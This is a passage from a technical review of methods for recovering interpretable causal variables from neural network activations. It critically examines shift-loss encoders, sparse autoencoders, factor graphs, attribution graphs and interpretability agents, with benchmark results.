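2. Taking logarithms gives q_c·ẑ = w_c·z + b(x) for every class c, where q_c are the learned weights. The term b(x) comes from the normalisation and is the same for every class.
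3. Subtracting the equation for one class from all the others removes b(x).
4. What remains is a set of linear equations that connects ẑ to z. With more classes than variables, we can solve it.

There must be enough classes, and the differences between their weights must point in enough independent directions. In the income example, the differences relative to class 4 are (0, 8), (2, 4) and (−2, 4), which span both dimensions. With only two classes, "yes" and "no", there would be one equation for two unknowns.

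In the second theorem, adding the shift loss means that A can only reorder and rescale the variables. If two inputs differ only in gender, their difference in ẑ is a multiple of the gender column of A. If this learned difference also has just one non-zero entry, so does that column. When this is true of every column, each learned coordinate is a single true variable times a constant.

We can check this using the blends z₂ + z₁ and z₂ − z₁ as coordinates. The male accountant is at (1, −1) and the female accountant is at (−1, 1). They differ in both coordinates, so the shift loss can't reach zero, as it can when the coordinates are gender and occupation.

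#### A coincidence and a hidden requirement

The learner doesn't know which inputs really differ in only one variable, so it can be misled by coincidences. In the coordinates z₁ + z₂ and z₂, the two accountants are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which correctly differ in one coordinate. But a high-earning woman at (0, 1) and a low-earning man at (0, −1) also differ in only one coordinate, although they differ in both gender and occupation.

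These blended coordinates therefore satisfy the shift loss for classes 2 and 3 and for classes 1 and 4, one pair for each variable, which Goyal and colleagues say is enough. In the proof in their NeurIPS submission, they try to exclude such cases by choosing a further input at a particular distance along the other variable, but no distance has the required effect for these coordinates. The other pairs of classes do rule them out, because high earners are at (2, 1) and (0, 1), and neither point differs from the male accountant's (1, 0) in just one coordinate. If the loss covers all six pairs of classes, only the true axes satisfy it.

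The affine theorem also requires, less obviously, that the classes be uncertain in the right way. With the weights above, a high earner has a probability of 0.88 for class 1, and the remaining 0.12 goes to class 2 for men and class 3 for women. Only that 0.12 distinguishes high-earning men from high-earning women in the class labels. If high earners always fall in class 1, as in the original income model, an encoder can discard their gender and still predict every class perfectly.

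### Recovering variables that the researchers knew

The scores that follow come from the same manuscript. Most of them measure one of three properties:

- Disentanglement is 1 if each learned coordinate reflects at most one true variable.
- Completeness is 1 if each true variable appears in just one coordinate.
- Informativeness measures how much the coordinates reveal about the true variables when taken together.

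A representation that blends its variables can have an informativeness of 1 and a disentanglement near 0.

In the synthetic experiments, Goyal and colleagues drew 20,000 samples of two or three normally distributed variables. They converted each sample into six or more observed numbers, using functions that ranged from weighted sums to products such as z₁z₂. Across six combinations of dimension and function, their method achieved disentanglement scores of 0.89 to 1.00. Encoders trained without the shift loss, either to reconstruct the data alone or to also predict the classes, scored between 0 and 0.54. Their informativeness was a perfect 1.0 in 11 of 12 cases, so they kept the information about the variables but usually mixed the variables together, as the algebra predicts.

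The biography experiments used the four simulated income classes and three language models. The table gives disentanglement.

| Language model | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction and prediction | With the shift loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Adding prediction raised informativeness from at most 0.57 to about 0.84 but barely improved disentanglement. The shift loss produced most of the improvement in disentanglement and also raised informativeness to at least 0.97.

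This is good evidence that the extra loss can select the right axes in text data, but weaker evidence that a researcher could do the same without labels. The team chose the number and size of the encoder's layers by searching for the best disentanglement score on validation data. Computing that score requires each person's true gender and occupation, so someone who didn't know the variables couldn't run this search.

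The classes also followed the income model exactly, with every high earner in class 1, so the logit-linear assumption didn't strictly hold. The method evidently works in at least one case that the theorems don't cover.

The answers were also simulated, and the encoder had between 2 and 16 layers. It might have found occupation levels already represented in the activations, or it might have learned from the labels which jobs belong together. Either could produce a high score, so the experiment shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the variables, but not that Llama uses those variables to judge incomes.

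### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular way to look for concepts without labels. An SAE is trained to find all the features in the activations at once, rather than just the few that mediate a chosen behaviour. Researchers must then work out what each feature means, often by showing a language model the texts that activate it, and then find the features that matter for the behaviour.

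The sparsity penalty does not guarantee that a feature corresponds to one concept. Suppose an activation is the sum of a direction for "woman" and a direction for "accountant", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If decoder directions have unit length, two separate features, each with the value 1, give a penalty of 2. A single feature for "woman accountant", pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours combined features when the autoencoder has room for one feature per combination. Features can also be too narrow. Goyal and colleagues mention an example from other researchers in which an SAE breaks "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

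The comparison used 64 ready-made SAEs, two for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, one SAE has about 32,000 features and the other about 128,000. The table shows the highest disentanglement in any layer.

| SAE features included | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The two most predictive of the behaviour class | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| The most predictive one for each true variable | 0.76 | 0.73 |

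The researchers' own method scored 0.86. The paper's main table compares this with 0.49, the SAE score when two features are chosen for predicting the class, because that is closest to what the method's encoder does. The 0.49 is favourable to SAEs because it comes from the best of 32 layers, which averaged 0.08, but larger SAEs reached 0.66. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the features, which gives an upper limit on what two features can do, SAEs scored no higher than 0.76.

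Informativeness helps to explain the gap. All the features of a smaller SAE together had an average informativeness of 0.95, but the best pairs of features in the table reached only 0.54 to 0.62. Gender and occupation level seem to be spread over many finer features. When the researchers included enough features to reach an informativeness of 0.95, disentanglement was at most 0.46.

The comparison is uneven, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Their encoder was trained on the four behaviour classes, which the two target variables had generated, whereas the SAEs had never seen those classes. The result is a good reason not to treat individual SAE features as the mediators of a chosen behaviour, but it provides little evidence about which method is better when no behaviour has been chosen.

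### Refusal, with axes named afterwards

The researchers then studied refusal, a behaviour of the language model itself. They collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that look harmful but aren't (a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example). They measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to answer each prompt with a phrase such as "I cannot", and sorted the prompts into high, medium and low probabilities of refusal. The encoder had to return two coordinates and received these three classes, but not the prompts' labels as harmful, harmless or harmful-looking.

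Without the shift loss, the three kinds of prompts formed distinct clusters, but neighbouring clusters differed in both coordinates. Adding the shift loss lined the clusters up with the axes, which Goyal and colleagues called "harmfulness" and "topic". Results for Qwen-7B were similar.

These names are plausible because a harmful prompt and its harmless lookalike share a topic, while the lookalike and an ordinary prompt are both harmless. But the study has no true variables to compare them with, so the only evidence is a plot and an interpretation of it. The three kinds of prompts also came from different collections, so a coordinate could reflect differences in wording or length. One could test the names by rewriting a harmless prompt to make it harmful, keeping its topic and style, and checking whether only the "harmfulness" coordinate changes.

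The alignment with the axes is weaker evidence than it looks that refusal depends on two quantities. The shift loss rewards the encoder for separating classes along single coordinates, and the guessed shifts must use both coordinates. With three classes, one obvious solution separates high from medium along one axis and medium from low along the other. A flexible encoder could find that arrangement even if refusal depended on only one quantity, such as how harmful a request seems.

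Goyal and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify whether sparse changes separate the classes in a given dataset or model. They take the refusal result as a sign that the assumption suits natural data, but the assumption helped produce the plot of that result, so the plot is weak evidence for it. A better check would be to repeat the training with one, two and three coordinates and see whether the second coordinate improves predictions on new prompts.

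The choice of classes matters just as much, since the method need not recover gender if a researcher merges classes 2 and 3 of the income example. Thresholds on the probability of refusal affect what the encoder can find in the same way. Clustering makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide how many clusters to use and which outputs count as refusals.

### From the encoder back to the network

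None of these experiments included an intervention on a language model. The definition of a causal differentiating concept refers to interventions on M, but M is unknown, so in practice the encoder learns from pairs of inputs that happen to differ in the right way. The results are therefore associational, although the method is called "causal", and belong on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

Like a probe's output, a clean "harmfulness" coordinate could predict refusals well even if the network didn't use what the coordinate measures. The identifiability theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the true z mediates the behaviour. They guarantee recovery of z if their assumptions hold, but they don't provide a way to test those assumptions.

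An intervention would also need a way to map changes in ẑ back to changes in the activations. The encoder compresses thousands of numbers into two, so many changes to g(x) would move ẑ by the same amount, and the method doesn't specify which to use. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues note that the method can't extract steering vectors, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. One could look for the smallest change to an earlier layer that moves one coordinate of ẑ and leaves the other fixed, then run the rest of the network and check whether its behaviour changes class as predicted. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control.

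High disentanglement scores don't predict the outcome of such a test. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares the usual correlational scores with the effects of steering a model with SAE features. The features acted on separate subspaces, but steering one generally affected many concepts, even when the training data contained every combination of concepts equally often.

### Sparse changes between pairs of texts

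Other assumptions can also make the variables identifiable. The alternatives below don't start from a behaviour class, so they recover factors behind texts or images, which might not mediate a given behaviour.

The method of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues comes closest to the shift loss, because it also relies on sparse changes. It uses pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all, and doesn't need labels for which ones changed. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes the adjective, the colour and the texture but keeps the shape and the object.

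They assume that activations encode concepts linearly, so that g(x) = Az. The difference between two activations is then A(z̃ − z), and every concept that the two texts share drops out. A sparse shift autoencoder compresses this difference, Δ, with an encoder r and reconstructs it with a decoder q, where both are affine maps. Training minimises

E‖Δ − q(r(Δ))‖², subject to E‖r(Δ)‖₀ ≤ β

The expression ‖r(Δ)‖₀ counts the non-zero coordinates, so β limits how many concepts may change in an average pair. In practice, the researchers replace this count with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

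Reconstruction alone again recovers the concepts only up to an invertible linear map. The limit on changes removes this ambiguity. If half of the pairs differ only in gender and the other half only in occupation, one of the true coordinates changes per pair, but both of the blends z₂ + z₁ and z₂ − z₁ change, which exceeds the limit if β is 1. The proof shows that any blending increases the average number of changes, provided that the pairs are varied enough.

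The pairs are "varied enough" if, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays fixed. Two concepts that always change together therefore can't be separated. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a pair may differ in every concept except one.

The theorem also requires the sizes of changes to vary continuously, so that a change in one concept has zero probability of exactly cancelling a change in another. Such cancellation let blended coordinates pass in the income example. A two-valued variable such as gender doesn't meet the continuity requirement. Finally, β must equal the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

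Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are mean correlations between the true concepts and the best-matching learned coordinates. GemmaScope is a large set of ordinary SAEs. The linear probe had access to the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
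| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The clearest gain is for correlated concepts, where, in theory, an ordinary SAE should struggle. There is almost no gain for refusal, and both methods do much worse than the probe. The real datasets came with ready-made contrasting pairs. The researchers say that sampling any two prompts would do, which would make the data very easy to collect, but the table includes no test of this.

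Unlike Goyal and colleagues' encoder, this method supplies a vector for each concept, because each column of the decoder is a direction in the activations. Adding a column to the activations changes one concept if the guarantee holds, but may change all of them if the method recovers concepts only up to a linear map.

To test this on biographies, the researchers took the column that correlated best with gender labels and added it to Gemma's last layer while the model continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Adding this column switched the text to female pronouns at a lower strength than adding a GemmaScope direction did. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where SAE vectors did no better than simple baselines.

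These are real interventions, but they act just before the model outputs a word, so they show that pronouns can be controlled without showing what normally determines them. The link between identifiability and control is also weaker than the theory implies. Steering became more accurate when the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were concepts, even though the correlation scores fell substantially.

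### Concepts as probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from how language models learn. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as tense or topic, generate both a text and its next word. A model that learns to predict the next word then has activations of approximately this form:

g(x) ≈ A · [log p(zᵢ | x), for every value of every concept] + b

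The activations are therefore a linear mixture of log-probabilities. For example, if a biography makes it 99% likely that its subject is a woman, log p(woman | x) is −0.01 and log p(man | x) is −4.6. The derivation requires that the text almost determines the concepts, that there are enough sufficiently different next words, and that swapping one next word for another changes the concepts' probabilities only slightly.

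In an ordinary SAE, a value of zero means that a feature is absent, and the penalty pushes values towards zero. But a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. Liu and colleagues therefore change the SAE to apply the penalty after an approximate exponential, which turns log-probabilities back into something like probabilities.

The theorem establishes the mixture but doesn't show that there is a unique way to undo it. For uniqueness, the paper relies on older results about sparse coding, which have their own conditions. It also acknowledges that several sparse solutions may fit real activations equally well, including some that capture noise. The method is therefore a better-motivated SAE, but it doesn't come with a complete guarantee.

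Its measured advantage is moderate. On 27 counterfactual text pairs, each differing in one concept, the new features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates of the log-probabilities, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. Classifiers trained on a few examples from each of 113 datasets often did better with the new features, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On eight datasets that differed from the training data, the new features did better in nearly every setting. None of these tests involved changing the activations and observing the model's output.

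### The simplest hierarchy of concepts

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators using causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. It treats concepts as forming levels, where abstract concepts result from combinations of detailed ones. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in certain arrangements, so the concept "bicycle" selects those arrangements from all the possible ones.

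In this setting, simplicity means few links between levels. Each detailed concept must be the only one shared by some group of more abstract concepts. If cats have fur and whiskers while pandas have fur and round ears, comparing the two animals isolates fur, the only part they share. But if knights and horses always appear together in the data, a learner will fuse them into one concept.

Given this condition and some assumptions about smoothness and variety, Kong and colleagues prove that each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable. They start with the text prompt, use its variation to identify the most abstract visual concepts, and work down one level at a time. The guarantee is slightly weaker than recovery up to order and scale, because the function may stretch some parts of a variable's range more than others, but it still ensures that no learned variable mixes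 several true ones.

The experiments follow the theory only loosely. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs, with a fixed number of active features, at three stages of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising process. They then used a standard causal discovery algorithm to connect the features. The theorem concerns models that reproduce the image distribution with sparse links between concepts, but a sparse reconstruction of activations doesn't ensure that.

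In interventions on the network, steering a feature for a cat's whole face changed the face's shape and fur, while steering a feature for the eyes left the rest of the face intact. Switching off the most active feature changed images far more at the earliest, noisiest stage (0.220 on a measure of perceptual difference) than at the latest (0.002). This is consistent with a hierarchy that runs from abstract to detailed, but any early disturbance has more time to spread.

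In a test of removing unwanted content, suppressing the relevant features reduced the rate at which a detector found nudity from 17.8% to 0.25%. The best rival method reached 0.36%, so precise control of an image generator doesn't seem to require identifiable concepts.

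## Learning the high-level model itself from a network's internals

Even a perfect encoder for gender and occupation level would not reveal whether one variable affects the other in the high-level model M. Suppose a biography reveals only that a woman works in a hospital. One network might estimate her occupation level from the workplace alone. Another might treat women in hospitals as nurses and men as doctors, so that gender affects the occupation level, which then affects the answer. An encoder could return the same two numbers for this biography in both networks, but changing the gender would change the occupation level only in the second. The encoder that Goyal and colleagues train comes with a rule for how the variables determine the behaviour class, but not for how they affect one another.

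Most earlier methods for learning abstractions require researchers to supply part of the high-level model. According to Saulus and colleagues, several learn the map between a network-like system and a high-level model but need data from both levels, so researchers must already have the high-level variables. Another method builds the high-level model around one variable that the researcher chooses in advance. Zhu and others avoided both requirements in 2024, but they assumed linear effects and allowed each low-level variable to belong to only one high-level variable.

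### Neurons that share parents and children

Saulus and colleagues start from the low-level data alone and look for a pattern in how neurons affect one another. If many neurons have the same causes and effects, neurons may be affecting one another through a few hidden variables, called factors. In a factor graph, every arrow runs from a neuron to a factor or from a factor to a neuron. Lopez and others used such graphs in 2022 to learn causal relations among large numbers of variables, such as genes.

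Take four neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 both affect neurons 3 and 4. We can record this in a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if neuron i affects neuron j. One factor, Z, is enough to reproduce it:

```
[ 0 0 1 1 ]     [ 1 ]
[ 0 0 1 1 ]  =  [ 1 ]  ⋄  [ 0 0 1 1 ]
[ 0 0 0 0 ]     [ 0 ]
[ 0 0 0 0 ]     [ 0 ]
     A            Q            Rᵀ
```

Q lists the neurons that feed the factor, and R lists the neurons that the factor feeds. The symbol ⋄ is the Boolean matrix product, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if at least one factor k has both Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1. With four neurons, there are four arrows with or without the factor. If ten neurons affected ten others, one factor would reduce the number of arrows from 100 to 20.

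The matrices record only which neurons affect which, so the factor also needs rules for computing it from some neurons and computing others from it. Suppose the factor is Z = X₁ + X₂, with X₃ = 2Z and X₄ = Z, where Xᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Neurons 1 and 2 then affect neurons 3 and 4 only through their sum. If X₄ were X₁ − X₂ instead, A would be the same, but the sum would no longer determine X₄.

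To get a high-level model with an arrow, we can add a fifth neuron and a second factor, Z′ = X₃ + X₄, with X₅ = Z′. Leaving out the neurons gives a model with two variables, Z and Z′, and the rule Z′ = 3Z. If X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, then Z = 3 and the rule gives Z′ = 9. This matches the neurons, since X₃ + X₄ = 6 + 3 = 9.

Now suppose we set neuron 3 to 10. This changes the rule for Z′ from 3Z to 10 + Z, without fixing either factor's value. The new rule gives 13, which matches the neurons' 10 + 3 = 13. Saulus and colleagues translate all interventions on neurons into edits of the high-level rules in this way. They prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons, whatever the distribution of inputs. Requiring this for every distribution rules out coincidences like the coin-turning switch, whose effect is invisible only because the coin is fair.

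### Anchors

The theorem assumes that we know the factors, but in practice we have to infer them, and several sets of factors might explain the same matrix. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has two kinds of anchor: at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one neuron that receives input only from that factor.

Suppose that factor a feeds neurons 4 and 5, while factor b feeds neurons 5 and 6. Neuron 1 feeds a, neuron 2 feeds b, and neuron 3 feeds both:

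| | Affects 4 | Affects 5 | Affects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We don't need to know beforehand which neurons are anchors, because their rows are the ones that don't contain another row. Here those are the rows for neurons 1 and 2, which show exactly what each factor feeds. Neuron 3's row combines these two. In the same way, the columns for neurons 4 and 6 show what feeds each factor. If every factor has both a row anchor and a column anchor, the factorisation is unique except for the order of the factors.

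This identifies the graph but not the factors' values, because we could rescale or relabel a factor and adjust the rules around it to compensate. If either the rules into the factors or the rules out of them are linear, each factor is identifiable up to scale and an additive constant. If neither set is linear, any invertible relabelling fits equally well.

Requiring anchors is weaker than requiring separate groups of neurons, as a constructive abstraction does, since neuron 3 may belong to both factors. Saulus and colleagues consider anchors plausible in large systems, where some neurons may contribute to only one concept. But the "and" network with its 20-degree rotation has no anchors for its two inputs, because each hidden neuron depends on both inputs. Networks that spread every variable over shared neurons would also lack anchors.

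### Training and simulations

The method learns the graph and the rules together. In each round of training, it

1. samples a graph from its current estimate of Q and R
2. computes each factor from the neurons that feed it
3. predicts the other neurons from the factors
4. adjusts the graph and the rules to make the recorded activations more probable.

The objective is

maximise E[ Σ log p(Xⱼ | the neurons that feed Xⱼ's factors) ]

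where the sum leaves out any neuron that the experimenter has set. Training must also satisfy three constraints: the graph has no cycles, every factor has its anchors, and the number of arrows stays below a limit. In a layered network, the neurons that feed a factor must come from earlier layers than the neurons it feeds. Saulus and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth rules, a better score on this objective also puts a tighter limit on the error of the abstraction.

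They tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. Across 13 settings in which at least one of the two sets of rules was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When neither set was linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, as the theory would suggest. In six of the settings, random rotations of the true factors still had correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the originals, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the learned factors. So the method usually found the right axes, but in the weakest setting it did only slightly better than a random mixture.

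Saulus and colleagues chose among training runs by how well each predicted held-out activations, which doesn't require the true factors, whereas Goyal and colleagues used the true labels to choose their encoder's size. But Saulus and colleagues built the correct number of factors into their simulations, and they acknowledge that their theory depends on knowing it. They judge the learned abstraction by how well it recovers the factors, and don't separately score the arrows between factors, which an encoder can't supply.

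### A network that tests divisibility by 6

For an example with real networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five small ones to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. Each network had 96 hidden neurons in three layers and was almost always right. The researchers recorded 200,000 ordinary runs, plus 500 runs for each neuron in which they replaced that neuron's activation with a value from another input. They then fitted three factors and compared them with the concepts a person might use. The last column allows for non-linear relations.

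| Concept | Best linear correlation | Best general correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (a control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The paper's summary figures are 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls, but only the result for divisibility by 2 is clear. The result for divisibility by 6 adds less evidence than it seems to, because every multiple of 6 is even, and a factor that encoded only evenness would already have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. The sum of the digits scores barely higher than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task.

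Saulus and colleagues say that the factors remain difficult to interpret. A poor match with "divisible by 3" could mean that the method failed, or that the networks use some other procedure, such as a heuristic that works only up to one million. This is a problem for any method that works without M, since it would be most useful where nobody knows what it should find.

The networks also don't fit the theory well. Every neuron in one layer affects every neuron in the next, so an exact factor graph would have a single factor between each layer and the next, passing on 32 activations at once. A model with three factors and a few arrows for each can only approximate such a network. The researchers did not test whether changing a learned factor changes a network's behaviour as the learned model predicts, and they leave that to future work.

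### Attribution graphs

Other researchers start with a single input and trace how the network reaches its answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network whose sparse features replace the neurons in a language model's MLP layers. When they substituted the largest version into an 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same for half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, they added the second network's errors back in and held the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matched the original model's exactly.

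The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a weight:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the less important nodes, typically keeping a tenth of them and reducing the share of the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes still remain, so researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Researchers group them into one supernode because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

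For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activations of a supernode. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, however, rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

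A supernode diagram looks much like a high-level model, and its arrows come from the network rather than from an expert's guess. But it describes only one prompt, so someone must still work out which parts hold for other inputs. The diagram also leaves out why the network moved information from one word to another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For example, "National" has little direct influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

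Human judgement matters most in grouping the features. Ameisen and colleagues chose groups to suit the claim they were making about each prompt, and found no automatic method that could do this adequately. Since then, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has reported results from giving a language model the features' descriptions and asking it to group them. Automated measures rated these groups as interpretable as those of human annotators. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals that required an intermediate step, one of the groups corresponded to that step. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an algorithm groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts, and people only vet the list of concepts. That project had not yet run causal tests. An interpretable group may not act as a unit in the network, so automatic groupings need to be tested with the same interventions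 as manual ones.

### Operations that work in another task

An arrow in a high-level model stands for a rule. If a network has learned that rule as a general operation, the operation should also work outside the task where researchers found it. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) define an operation by what it does to values, regardless of where in the network it happens. To test a proposed operation O, they write a value z into the activations, let the network continue, and read the result at a later point. The result should be close to O(z), including for values and contexts that they didn't use to fit O.

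One of their tasks is to look up an entry in a table of people. They propose two operations: SELECT picks a record, and LOAD reads a field from it. Suppose one prompt asks for the job in the first record, Alice's, and another, with a different table, asks for Bob's city. The researchers copy the activations that follow SELECT from the first prompt into the second. The model then outputs Alice's city from the second table. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. If the activations held the answer to the first prompt, the model would have output Alice's job instead. The activations therefore act as a pointer to a record, and the rest of the network can use that pointer with any field.

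The researchers also linked LOAD, ADD and COMPARE, which they had found in three separate tasks, using connections fitted beforehand and left unchanged. The new task was to look up a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. In Qwen, the chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% when the last operation received the model's own internal state for the correct comparison. When the researchers redirected LOAD to another sensor, the answer changed accordingly in 99% of cases. The chain recognised only 42% of ties.

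This is strong evidence that the operations are reusable, but the chain doesn't explain how Qwen does the sensor task. Qwen was right only 33% of the time when asked for an immediate answer, and the chain needed an external program to run each operation and pass on its result. A test of LOAD, ADD and COMPARE in their normal use is more relevant to explanation. Chen and colleagues took two prompts with different answers and swapped only the small part of the activations that an operation uses. The answer switched in 89% to 99% of cases. When they swapped everything except that part, it switched in at most 0.6%, so the information evidently passes through that part rather than the rest of the activations.

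People still supply much of the high-level model's structure. In one experiment, an algorithm received eight unlabelled internal states and tried all 840 ways to arrange them in a two-by-four grid. The best arrangement exactly matched the two possible records and the four fields. But the researchers had chosen the task and the shape of the grid. The tasks are also highly structured and involve only a few operations.

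### Roles and fillers

Some high-level variables don't fit easily into a fixed list. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that processes them correctly must represent which word is in which position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe such representations as pairs of fillers (the words) and roles (their positions). Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the whole structure becomes

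W( Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ ) + b

The product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the filler to its role. W and b convert the sum to the network's coordinates.

The researchers choose a set of roles, fit the vectors to a network's activations, and replace the activations with the formula's output. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured the information the network uses to answer. They did this in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied. Accuracy with the formula was within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on each of six tasks, which covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar.

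They then edited single pairs. For example, in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, this worked 90.3% of the time on average. The fitting involved no interventions, unlike in distributed alignment search (DAS), so the success of the edits is more independent evidence that the model uses the structure.

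McCoy and colleagues say that the researcher must propose the roles, and for GPT-OSS the best ones came from a separate parsing procedure for each task. A good fit doesn't show that the network uses those roles. A formula that records each item's position from both ends of a list can reproduce the results of one that counts only from the left, so it would fit a network of either kind. The method also describes what the activations contain, but not how the network gets from "7 + -6 * 3" to -11. It can therefore supply structured variables for a high-level model, but not the rules that connect them.

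### Candidate models proposed by AI agents

All of these methods need someone to propose operations, roles or groups, and researchers have started to give this work to AI agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies one component of a network at a time. It examines the component's activations, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and writes and runs code to test the hypothesis by intervention. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another. At the end, it describes the whole task.

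The test set consists of 84 small transformers, with 163 components in total, that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. This makes it possible to mark the answers, and the agent can't simply remember them from published papers, as it might with a famous circuit. The researchers ran the agent with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
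|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

There are only five types of component, and always choosing the most common one would score 44%, so the descriptions are a harder test. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or hypotheses the agent never resolved. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the agent running on Claude explained 8 of 10 components correctly, though in this case it might have known the published analysis. These models are no longer the strongest available, so current agents would probably do better.

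The agent receives the circuit in advance, so it only has to explain its parts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let agents search for features as well. Their agents propose competing explanations of a feature and write prompts designed to distinguish them, which gave better explanations than asking for a label once. But this method explains single features and doesn't produce rules that connect them into a model.

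Not everyone agrees that agents should propose causal models. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that they should help with data and methods but not supply any arrows or causal conclusions, because it is otherwise unclear whether a claim rests on evidence or on associations in text. This is a serious concern for data about people, such as the personality survey in the paper's case study, where experiments are difficult. In a neural network, anyone can test a proposed arrow by intervention, so its source matters less. The source matters more if the same agent also designs the test, the step that Khan and colleagues found least reliable. An agent can also try far more candidates than a person, and some wrong ones will pass by luck. The final test should therefore use inputs and interventions that the agent neither chose nor saw while revising its hypothesis.
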